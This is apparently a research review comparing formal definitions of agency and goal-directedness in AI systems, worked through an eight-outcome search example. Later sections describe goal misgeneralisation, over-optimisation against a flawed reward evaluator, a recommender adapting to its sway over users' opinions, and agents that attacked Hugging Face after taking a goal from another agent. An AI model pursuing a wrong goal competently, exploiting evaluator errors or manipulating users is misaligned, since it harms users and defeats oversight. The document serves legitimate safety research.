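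Suppose someone replaces a heater with a device that cools the room when switched on. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. If its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

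By the definition in "Discovering Agents", most policies trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training ends and the policy is frozen, because they generally won't adapt to a change in what their actions do. The system that includes the training process is an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. According to the paper, the creation process is often relevant when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

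A frozen policy can still be effective and dangerous. A heat-seeking missile's guidance program would probably not adapt if someone reversed the controls, but it can hit its target while they work normally. The definition picks out who or what would correct the policy if its consequences changed, which for a frozen policy is usually its makers.

### Actors and critics

The agents that the algorithm finds also depend on how finely we divide a system. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate.

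Suppose action A earns 3, action B earns 5, and the critic has learned both rewards. The actor chooses B. If someone swaps the rewards but holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor keeps choosing B. If the critic can relearn, its estimates change to 5 for A and 3 for B, and the actor switches to A. The actor therefore responds to the change in rewards only through the critic, which responds to it directly.

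The algorithm finds two agents here. The actor's goal is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is a small error in its estimates. Neither agent's goal is the reward itself. But if the model leaves out the critic and its estimates, the algorithm finds a single agent whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate, at different levels of detail.

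They suggested the simpler description without proving that it was valid. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by showing that changes to the detailed model and the corresponding changes to the simpler one give matching results, and that the single agent responds optimally with the reward as its goal. This matters for hybrids such as AlphaZero because testing the network and the search separately could miss a goal that the whole system pursues.

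Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, grouping together parts that never adapt cannot produce an agent that adapts. One condition is that the simpler description created by the grouping preserves every distinction among the inputs to the supposed decision. Without such a condition, a fixed rule could look adaptive because the description leaves out some of what the system observes.

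Leaving variables out of a model can also change which of the others are labelled as decisions or goals. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and it gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal.

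### Rearranging the eight outcomes

In the eight-outcome example, we can treat the path and its value as object-level variables. The mechanism for the value is the arrangement, and the mechanism for the path is the system's policy. Every system receives the arrangement before it moves, so switching from arrangement one to arrangement two is a mechanism intervention. The table shows the results, which are original calculations and assume that the searching systems take the first of any tied paths.

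| System | Arrangement one | Arrangement two | Moves that ever respond | When moves no longer matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | any path | any path | none | no response |
| Fixed path | LLL | LLL | none | no response |
| Full search | LLL | RLL | all three | stops responding |
| Hybrid | LLL | LRL | second and third | stops responding |
| Stored copy | LLL | LRL | second and third | depends on its default |

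The fixed path reached the best outcome in arrangement one, but it doesn't respond, so it gets the same result as the rock. Full search, the hybrid and the stored copy all respond. The value has no further effects, so they also pass the first test for a goal.

For the second test, every path must lead to the same value, so that the moves don't affect the outcome. We can then change that value from 3 to 8 and see whether the path changes. Full search and the hybrid take LLL both times. The stored copy has no entry for either case, so it follows the default its builder chose. If the default is always LLL, the copy also takes the same path both times and passes.

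But the builder could instead write each arrangement as an eight-digit number, with the paths in the same order as before, and make the copy use the nearest smaller entry when there is no exact match. When every value is 3, the copy looks up 33333333 and uses the entry for 32876541, which sends it to LRL. When every value is 8, it uses the entry for 87654321, which sends it to LLL. It fails because it keeps responding although its moves have no effect. Whether the copy has a goal then depends on a default that it never uses in ordinary conditions.

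The hybrid breaks the assumption of optimal response if we treat its whole path as one decision aimed at the highest value, because it finds the best outcome in only half of all arrangements. We can avoid this by treating the three moves as separate variables and using the version of the hybrid that compares outcomes from its actual position. The first move never responds to anything, so the algorithm treats it as part of the environment. The algorithm labels the second and third moves as decisions, which are optimal given where the first move led.

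This division matches the one between the hybrid's heuristic and its search. However, a table indexed by position, with a suitable default, would get the same labels. The algorithm distinguishes moves that depend on their consequences from moves that don't, whether or not the system compares alternatives.

The copy's table is fixed, like a trained network's weights, but the copy still responds to a rearrangement because it receives the arrangement as an input. A chess network receives only the position, so a change in the rules can affect its policy only through retraining. Language models resemble the copy because a user can describe changed consequences in the prompt, and the model may act differently although its weights stay the same.

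*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive depends on the standard we choose. A fixed table that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if adapting means changing the response to the same input.

### Planners with outdated simulators

A planner can also fail to adapt because it relies on a simulator, a built-in model of what each action leads to. In chess, AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game as its simulator. If someone changed the rules without updating the simulator, the search would keep finding good moves for the old game. The planner on its own would then not be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, like the thermostat with a reversed heater. It would still be an optimiser under a definition by internal search.

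The same failure occurs in the eight-outcome example if full search still has arrangement one in memory when the real outcomes follow arrangement two. It takes LLL and gets 2 instead of 8. Planning again after each move doesn't help. If someone pushes it to the right after its first move, it heads for RLR, which is listed as 7 in its memory, and gets 1. Full search would have passed the earlier push test, because that test moved the system without changing the paths' outcomes.

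Updating a hybrid's simulator may not be enough for it to adapt, because its heuristics can be out of date too. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, tested this on simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained networks under normal gravity, then increased gravity and gave the searching systems an updated simulator.

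Their own method, PA-MCTS, gives each action the score

α × old value + (1 − α) × search estimate,

and picks the action with the highest score. The old value comes from the network trained before the change, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how much that value counts. To take some invented figures, suppose the network values action A at 10 and action B at 4, while a search with the new simulator estimates them at 2 and 6. With α = 0.5, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so the outdated heuristic prevails. With α = 0.25, A scores 4 and B scores 5.5, so the search prevails.

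The table shows their average scores on the pole problem, where the best possible was 2,500.

| Gravity (m/s²) | Old network alone | Search alone | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |

At about twice normal gravity, the old policy still worked perfectly, so there was nothing to gain by changing it. At five times normal gravity, it failed almost completely, while both hybrids did well. PA-MCTS did much better than search alone, so the old values still contained useful information.

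AlphaZero did much worse on the problem of crossing a slippery frozen lake. When the ice became so slippery that a move went in the intended direction only a third of the time, search alone scored 0.87, PA-MCTS 0.94 and AlphaZero 0.11, about the same as the old network. A likely reason is that AlphaZero's network guides the search from inside, whereas PA-MCTS adds the old values only after the search has finished. If so, this kind of definition can classify two hybrids with the same simulator differently, depending on whether the heuristic guides the search or is added afterwards.

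PA-MCTS also needs a suitable α. Pettet and colleagues chose it by trying several values in the updated simulator, which took about 80 seconds. Updating the AlphaZero network took 31,800 seconds (nearly nine hours), so the creation process can adapt too, but much more slowly.

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test of how quickly a planner that learns its simulator from experience adapts to a changed reward. The planner first learns a task with two exits, worth 4 and 2. The experimenters then reduce the better exit's reward to 1 and let the planner explore only the area around that exit. Finally, they start the planner midway between the exits and measure how much more training it needs before it reliably heads for the exit worth 2.

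A good planner should switch at once, because it only needs to update one reward in its simulator and plan again. In a small grid, a planner with an accurate simulator did so and scored 0. A system that learned a simulator but planned poorly lost the equivalent of about 1,700 training steps. Two methods without a simulator lost the equivalent of about 14,900 and 39,500 steps.

Larger learned planners did less well. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted poorly to local changes, and that earlier work had found the same of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own simulator. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that the standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer failed to adapt to a change even though they had played almost optimally before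 it.

### Objections, and what interventions add

MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The algorithm can give different results for the same system depending on whether the model includes mechanism variables. Their example is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it. If the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, and the model has no mechanism variables, the algorithm finds no agent. If the model is redrawn with mechanism variables, the algorithm finds one.

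The objection also applies to the eight-outcome example. We could treat the arrangement as something each system observes instead of as a mechanism. The mechanism for the value would then be the rule that a path is worth its listed value. Suppose we change this rule, without telling the systems, so that a path listed as 8 is worth 1 and a path listed as 1 is worth 8. Even full search would still choose the path listed as 8. None of the five systems would respond to the change, so none would count as an agent.

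Requiring the experimenter to tell each system about the change would not fully resolve this, because full search has no input for receiving that information. Someone would have to edit its code, and we would then have to decide whether that person was part of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of variables, and advise including only variables that someone could clearly measure and change.

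A second objection is that the verdict is all-or-nothing. A system that changes its policy slightly in response to one intervention gets the same label as one that responds perfectly to all of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to grade adaptation. Van Seijen and colleagues' score measures how long adaptation takes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks kinds of adaptation. Thermostats rank lowest because they don't adapt. Language models adapt through their context, some robotic grippers by updating their policies after success or failure, and people by reconsidering how they learn.

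Jørgensen and colleagues measured how well an agent model predicts the effects of interventions. They simulated five countries whose citizens voted on pollution levels, modelled each country as a single agent, and changed the citizens' preferences. When countries used median voting, the agent model's prediction error was 89% lower than the error from assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it was 9% higher. A hybrid could also be tested this way, by measuring how well a proposed goal predicts the hybrid's behaviour after each change.

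MacDermott and colleagues also call the discovery algorithm theoretical, whereas they computed MEG in small environments. The algorithm can draw an arrow after a single response, but the experimenter has to try every relevant change to rule one out. This takes too long in most real systems, so the algorithm may fail to find an agent only because nobody made the right change.

Interventions may help to distinguish a system's real goal from one that coincides with it only in familiar conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG lacks this advantage.

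Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that chooses items to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Its recommendations also change users' opinions. An earlier analysis had concluded that the recommender had no incentive to manipulate those opinions, because it optimised predicted clicks and not real ones. But if its makers trained the user model on past behaviour, a change in how content affects opinions would change the predicted clicks and then the recommendations. The recommender would be adapting to its own influence on users, which is evidence that the influence is not accidental. A recommender whose user model did not depend on how opinions change could make the same recommendations today, and MEG would give both recommenders the same score.

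## Which verdicts survive a change of design or description

The next table lists the verdicts on the eight-outcome example. All figures for the example are original calculations. The agent-or-device probabilities come from the balanced run of 80 arrangements, and the scores in bits are averages over all 40,320 arrangements.

| System | Searches internally | Recovers from the push | Optimisation power (bits) | Probability of being an agent | MEG (bits) | Moves that adapt |
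|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | no | only by chance | 1.09 | above 0.99 | 0 | none |
| Fixed path | no | no | 1.09 | below 0.01 | 0 | none |
| Full search | yes | if it plans again | 3.00 | above 0.99 | 3.00 | all three |
| Hybrid | yes | if it compares from its actual position | 2.34 | below 0.01 | 1.22 | second and third |
| Stored copy | no | if its table covers every position | 2.34 | below 0.01 | 1.22 | second and third |

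The fixed path is the only system on which all the definitions agree. It does not search, recover or adapt, and it scores no better than chance. The definitions nearly agree about full search. They disagree most about the hybrid and its copy, which clearly pass some tests and clearly fail others.

Definitions can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. We learn more by changing one thing about the hybrid system, or about how an observer describes it, and seeing which verdicts change.

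### Replacing the search with a stored policy

Distilling the hybrid into the stored copy changes the internal-search verdict from yes to no and makes the system much harder to retarget. Optimisation power, MEG and the agent-or-device probability stay the same because they depend only on behaviour. The adaptation verdict also stays the same, unless the experimenter tries cases missing from the table.

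Whether a definition's verdict should change after distillation depends on what we want to learn from it. Distillation does not affect outcomes in familiar conditions, so the verdict should stay the same if we want to know how strongly the system pushes towards good outcomes there. It should change if we want to know what the system will do when a path is suddenly worth 20. Since a single yes-or-no answer cannot serve both purposes, it seems better to report a behavioural score with the range of conditions in which we expect it to hold, and to use knowledge of the system's internals to estimate that range.

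Real distillation also changes behaviour, so a chess network that plays worse than the engine it learned from would probably get lower behavioural scores. The lower scores would result from weaker play and would not show that the measure had detected the missing search.

### Moving the boundary

If we leave the hybrid's search out of the system, the remaining rule goes left and then chooses at random. It averages 1.09 bits of optimisation power and 0 bits of MEG, the same as the random chooser.

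We can also move the boundary outwards to include the stored copy's builder. Together, the copy and builder do contain a search, and they would adapt to a path worth 20 because the builder could add an entry for it. Kenton and colleagues' verdict on frozen policies changes in the same way when we include the training process. The copy's optimisation power and MEG on the original arrangements stay the same, because including the builder doesn't change the paths the copy takes.

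Counting the person who runs a system as part of it can also change the scores. Suppose someone compares the hybrid's choice with the four paths on the right and takes the best. Together, the person and the hybrid always reach the 8 and score 3 bits on both measures. An observer who saw only the results might credit the hybrid with all 3 bits.

If the human is outside the system's boundary, the system may adapt to them. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system whose actions a human can override. An ideal agent would choose a different policy if the human overrode it differently, so their algorithm identifies the agent's policy as depending on the human's rule for overriding it.

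A definition should respond to these changes, because the hybrid alone and the hybrid with a supervisor are different systems with different abilities. It would be a mistake to report a verdict without saying which system it describes. A sensible boundary includes all the parts that will operate together and anything that can change the policy during the period of interest. For example, if a company retrains a model every month, an assessment of what the model might do over the next year has to include the training process, though an assessment of what it might do tomorrow can leave it out.

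### Merging, splitting and renaming variables

Suppose an observer records only whether an outcome is good (7 or 8) or poor (anything less). A good outcome now scores 2 bits of optimisation power and a poor one scores 0. The hybrid's average falls from 2.34 to 1.57 bits, and its MEG falls from 1.22 to 0.91. Full search falls from 3 to 2 bits on both measures, so it still scores higher than the hybrid. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a finer variable with a two-valued one can change a MEG score.

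Splitting a path into three moves changes some of the probabilities that a system is an agent rather than a device, but it doesn't change MEG. Adding switches that reset themselves enlarges the basin of attraction in Flint's definition. Relabelling the arrangement as an observation can remove a positive verdict from the adaptation test.

A good definition should give the same verdict when only the labels change. Rules for choosing variables can prevent some errors. Kenton and colleagues advise that a variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and that one variable's value should never rule out another's by logic alone. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of two agents, one that wants more bicycles in the world and one that wants fewer. If each agent's satisfaction were a separate variable, the two would be linked logically rather than causally. They therefore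 define both utilities as functions of one variable, the number of bicycles.

Such rules still allow many descriptions. Jørgensen and colleagues judge a merge sound if the merged model correctly predicts the effects of changes to the original system. The same merge can pass for one design and fail for another. In their voting simulation, modelling each country as a single agent worked best under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, in which voters pay for the effect of their choices on others, and failed when a randomly chosen citizen decided. They also show that a group may fail to qualify as a collective agent under the usual standard of rationality, best response, but qualify under another.

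Merging the hybrid's three moves into one path loses no information, but the goal must change with the variables, from the highest value still within reach to the highest value on the left. If the merge is sound, we should expect the verdicts before and after it to translate into each other, though their wording may differ.

### Raising the search budget

We can vary the amount of search gradually by letting a system compare only the first few paths in the list, starting with LLL. Comparing one path gives the fixed path, comparing four gives the hybrid, and comparing eight gives full search.

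| Paths compared | Average value | Searches internally | Optimisation power (bits) | Probability of being an agent | MEG (bits) | Moves that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | no | 1.09 | below 0.01 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 6.0 | yes | 1.68 | below 0.01 | 0.32 | third |
| 4 | 7.2 | yes | 2.34 | below 0.01 | 1.22 | second and third |
| 5 | 7.5 | yes | 2.55 | above 0.99 | 1.62 | all three |
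| 8 | 8.0 | yes | 3.00 | above 0.99 | 3.00 | all three |

A definition should respond gradually to this change, because the results improve gradually. Optimisation power and MEG do, but the internal-search verdict does not. In the agent-or-device test, the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device jumps from near 0 to near 1 when the system compares a fifth path, although that path adds only 0.3 to the average value. The underlying evidence changes more smoothly, but over 80 arrangements it adds up to a probability near 0 or 1.

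The two graded measures also space the systems differently. A system that compares seven paths scores 2.88 bits of optimisation power and 2.43 bits of MEG. Comparing the eighth path adds only 0.13 bits to the first score but 0.57 to the second. MEG rises more because it is lower for systems that are harder to predict, and an observer who expects even occasional mistakes has to allow for one in every prediction. Neither scale is obviously right, so calling one system "twice as goal-directed" as another means little without specifying the measure.

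### Does agency need a reference frame?

Some of these changes alter the system, and others alter only the description. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no one can determine whether something is an agent without making choices of the second kind. They call these choices a reference frame. They take agency to need four properties, and argue that each requires a choice:

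- An agent must be an individual, so the observer has to draw a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.
- It must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Whether an analysis finds such a source depends on which causal variables it includes.
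- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a goal that values every outcome equally fits any behaviour at all. The observer needs some principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to exclude empty goals.
- It must adapt, and the observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count.

The argument makes a convincing case that choices are needed, which the boundary and variable tests above support, but a less convincing case that those choices are arbitrary. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

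A verdict can require a frame and still be the same in every frame. The fixed path's route never depends on the arrangement, so it fails to adapt under any standard that requires a response to the arrangement. Agency requires all four properties, including adaptation, so under those standards the fixed path is not an agent, whatever boundary or goal the observer chooses.

Even if several frames are possible, some may be better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between them, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one way. If that works, we would still be choosing the frame, but we would have reasons for our choice.

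### Can any test measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue for a stronger conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that neither behaviour nor internal structure can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness.

Their main objection to behavioural tests is that goals have no natural level of detail. It is unclear, for example, whether a mouse's goal of "obtaining cheese" would include gaining the legal right to it. They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether it counts as seeking the black hole may depend on how we model its choices. This is not a problem for MEG, at least. The mouse's score is zero whether or not we treat the two routes as different states, because both directions lead to the same utility and the model therefore gives each a probability of one half.

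Two objections to testing for goals by examining a system's internals are that different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Nothing in its brain would then represent cheese as such, even though it reliably finds cheese.

These objections are stronger against either kind of test alone than against both together. The hybrid and the stored copy serve the same goal by different mechanisms, so no single internal pattern can identify that goal in every system. But researchers may still identify it in a particular system, as they identified plans in the Sokoban networks. With the mouse, an experimenter who had found the representation of yellow could put out a yellow block and see whether the mouse approached it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness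 in Language Model Agents* combines the two kinds of evidence.

Some uncertainty would remain, because there will always be two goals that no test has yet separated. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful in suitable settings if their users state the assumptions prominently. A score that measures only how well a model fits a system could still predict the system's behaviour well.

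They would prefer to simulate AI systems in realistic surroundings and observe features such as persistence, without first attributing a goal to the systems. The observer must still decide what to simulate and what counts as persisting. They acknowledge that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

### Reading internal states as beliefs

One way to limit the observer's freedom is to require that an interpretation stay consistent as the system runs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when an observer can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden and must be inferred from observations.

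The observer assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states, giving probabilities for the hidden states of the world. For the interpretation to hold, each input must move the machine to an internal state whose assigned belief matches the one Bayes' rule gives. Each output must also be the best action for the belief and goal the observer assigned.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. Suppose m is 0.5. The machine's rule is to output action 2 whenever m is at least 0.1188, so it does so here. In the assumed problem, this action leaves a 45% chance that the world is in the first state. If the machine then receives input 1, which has a probability of 0.9 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, Bayes' rule gives

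(0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine computes its next state with a different formula, 9/5 − 72 ÷ (5m + 60), which also gives 0.648. The two methods agree for every value of m and both inputs, and the machine's rule for choosing actions is known to be optimal for the assumed problem.

The assigned beliefs must be consistent but need not be true. Full search still qualifies when it works from an outdated arrangement, because it acts sensibly on false beliefs. The verdict therefore doesn't change when the surroundings change, whereas the result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on whether the policy would respond to such a change. Biehl and Virgo also don't consider how the machine was created.

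However, the consistency test excludes very little. Everything the hybrid does fits reading it either as wanting the highest value on the left, or as wanting the highest value anywhere but believing that every path on the right is worthless. The stored copy also passes if we read it as certain, whenever it retrieves a path, that this path is the best on the left. Even the fixed path passes if we read it as certain that LLL is always best.

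McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system described by its inputs and outputs has at least one reading in terms of goals and beliefs, though that reading may be trivial. They also prove that a policy can be the only optimal one under some reading exactly when it is deterministic. Of the five systems in the example, this separates the random chooser from the other four, but it does not separate the fixed path from full search. McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of readings as a strength, because it reflects Dennett's view that taking the intentional stance is a choice.

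Biehl and Virgo's requirement of exact Bayesian updating may also be too strict for real AI systems. An interpretation that treats AlphaZero's approximate position values as beliefs would probably fail, even though trivial interpretations of the same program would pass.

### Stating the frame

A natural reply is that depending on a frame does no harm if the observer states the frame and keeps to it. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the ground, but that doesn't make velocity subjective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defends claims about agents in this way. Its definitions depend on stated choices, such as what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match.

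This reply answers the charge that verdicts are merely personal, since two observers who use the same frame will get the same result. But it helps less when two reasonable frames rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose an early stopper goes through the eight paths in order and takes the first one worth 6 or more. It looks at only 2.25 of them on average and is equally likely to get 6, 7 or 8. The next table gives MEG scores in bits for two goals an observer might reasonably assume.

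| Assumed goal | Hybrid | Early stopper |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the 8 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Reach 6 or more | 0.99 | 1.42 |

The hybrid reaches the 8 half the time and the early stopper a third of the time, but the hybrid ends with 5 or less in about 7% of arrangements, which the early stopper never does. Each ranking is correct once its goal is stated, but we still can't tell from that which system is more goal-directed.

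Speeds can also change order with the frame of reference. If two cars travel in the same direction at 50 and 60 kilometres per hour, the first is slower relative to the road. Relative to a lorry moving alongside the second car, the first moves at 10 kilometres per hour and the second is at rest. This causes no confusion because a simple rule converts velocities between frames, and the cars' velocities differ by 10 kilometres per hour in both. MEG has no such rule for converting scores between goals. The hybrid's score of 0.60 for one goal doesn't determine its score of 0.99 for the other, so an observer has to calculate each score from how often the hybrid reaches each value. Those frequencies are the closest thing here to a frame-independent fact, and publishing them would let others calculate scores for their own goals.

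Some rankings hold whichever minimum value the observer sets as the goal. Full search always scores at least as high as both systems because it always reaches the 8, and the hybrid never scores below the system that compares only two paths. To rank the hybrid against the early stopper, the observer first has to decide whether it matters more to reach the best outcome or to avoid a poor one.

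## Which verdicts help predict dangerous behaviour

Observers can disagree about whether the hybrid or the early stopper is more goal-directed, but developers who have to decide whether to release a system mainly need to know what it will do. A verdict about optimisation could help them predict four things:

- Whether the system will keep going when something blocks its way. Flint's definition tests this directly, by disturbing a system while it runs.
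- Which objective it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Definitions by internal search, prediction and adaptation could all help here, because each requires the observer to identify an objective.
- How its behaviour will change if it has more computing time. A search inside the system can use the extra time, and optimisation power measures how far the results then move up a ranking.
- How easily someone could turn it to another goal, which is what retargetability measures.

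### Persistence when something goes wrong

Whether a system persists with a task depends partly on how fully it uses its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares a model's results with what it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. It estimates those abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model was given three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%.

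The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the builder's towers shows what the model could achieve if it fully used its ability. That height counts as a score of 1, and picking blocks at random counts as 0.

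Two blocks picked at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest total 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm but only reaches 16.4 cm. It gains 1.4 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.3 cm, so it scores 0.61.

Of the eight models tested in spring 2025, none clearly used its full ability on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

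In another test, the researchers asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it fall at a set height, and recorded whether they rebuilt it. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks also rebuilt more. This suggests that persistence on one task helps predict persistence on another, at least among tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed below the level its ability allowed.

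However, persistence does not always come from pursuing a goal. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, which looks persistent but is closer to a habit. The scores also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring may be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

The experiment also did not test whether a persistent model stays within limits. Rebuilding a fallen tower is harmless, but a model that is equally persistent in trying to get past a locked door may cause damage. Both obstacles count as disturbances under Flint's definition, so a tester who uses it to assess danger has to record which obstacles the system was supposed to leave alone.

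### The objective in unfamiliar situations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralisation, or competent pursuit of the wrong goal, in several video games. In the best-known case, a network was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the network still jumped over the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin.

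In the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" predict the same behaviour, so MEG would give both goals the same score however many of those levels an observer watched. The two goals predict different behaviour in the levels where the coin has been moved. The paper's formal definition uses the agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues to distinguish a system that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has stopped working.

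Incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model that predicts the results of its actions and another that evaluates those results. Improving the first model should reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the second model is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the system will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

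More varied training can help networks tell the real goal from the substitute, as it did in the 2021 experiments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) investigates why ordinary training often fails to teach this distinction. Suppose that the coin is at the end in 99% of training levels, and that a network that always runs to the end scores 1 in those levels and 0 in the others. That network averages 0.99, while a network that seeks the coin averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce either network.

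Minimax regret instead judges a network by its worst level, the one where its regret (the best possible result minus the actual result) is largest. The network that runs to the end has a regret of 1 in the levels where the coin is elsewhere, so training that gets close to the smallest possible worst-case regret would rule it out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average result, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find a policy with the smallest worst-case regret. No training method can penalise a mistake that never shows up in any level, so minimax regret still needs some levels that reveal the mistake.

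An experimenter faces the same difficulty when choosing tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reflected and rotated its grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so its navigation seemed robust. But in grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Rotating the grids alone would not have revealed this attraction to keys.

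Interventions therefore help only if someone thinks of the right ones, and knowing the system's internals can suggest which to try. In the coin game, for example, if a network represented the end of the level but not the coin, moving the coin would be an obvious test.

### More computing at run time

Extra computing time lets a system compare more candidates, but the results improve only if its evaluator is good enough. Suppose the evaluator in the eight-outcome example scores every outcome correctly except the worst, which it scores as 9 instead of 1. A system samples paths at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the highest-scoring one. The next table gives calculations made for this report.

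| Paths sampled | Average score from the faulty evaluator | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 6.81 | 4.94 |
| 4 | 7.86 | 4.55 |
| 8 | 8.53 | 3.28 |
| 16 | 8.87 | 1.82 |
| 64 | 9.00 | 1.00 |

As the number of samples grows, the evaluator's score keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then falls to the lowest possible level. This over-optimisation happens because the system mostly benefits from the evaluator's correct scores when it draws a few samples, but almost always finds the evaluator's error when it draws many.

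Full search with this evaluator gets 1 in every arrangement. Its optimisation power is 3 bits if we rank outcomes by the evaluator's scores and 0 bits if we rank them by their true values. The two figures are useful together because a system that scores high on its own ranking and low on ours is effective at the wrong thing. The hybrid with the same evaluator averages 4.2 because its go-left rule keeps it away from the wrongly scored path in half of all arrangements.

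In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in language models. They used a large model that scores answers as a substitute for human judgement, and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then selected the best of n answers according to an imitation and checked the chosen answers against the original. The improvement in the original's score followed the formula

d × (α − β × d),

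where d is the square root of the divergence that the selection causes, in nats, and the numbers α and β depend on the imitation.

The formula gives a curve that rises, peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 148 answers. The gain would disappear at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. Because divergence grows slowly with n, a system can sample a great many answers before selection makes it worse than no selection.

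Selection can also fail with newer models. In experiments that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, comparing candidates greatly improved a model's programs but seemed to worsen its answers to questions of judgement. The search procedure was the same in both cases, so an observer who found it inside a system could not have predicted from that alone whether more computing would help. The observer also needs to test the evaluator, preferably on the unusual candidates that a long search is likely to find.

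### What a change of goal requires

A user can give a language model a new task in one sentence, whereas giving the stored copy a new goal may require rewriting its whole table. An attacker can exploit how easily the model can be redirected, but a developer can also use this to correct it. According to Levine, the agents that attacked Hugging Face took on their goal from another agent, so the new goal does not have to come from a person.

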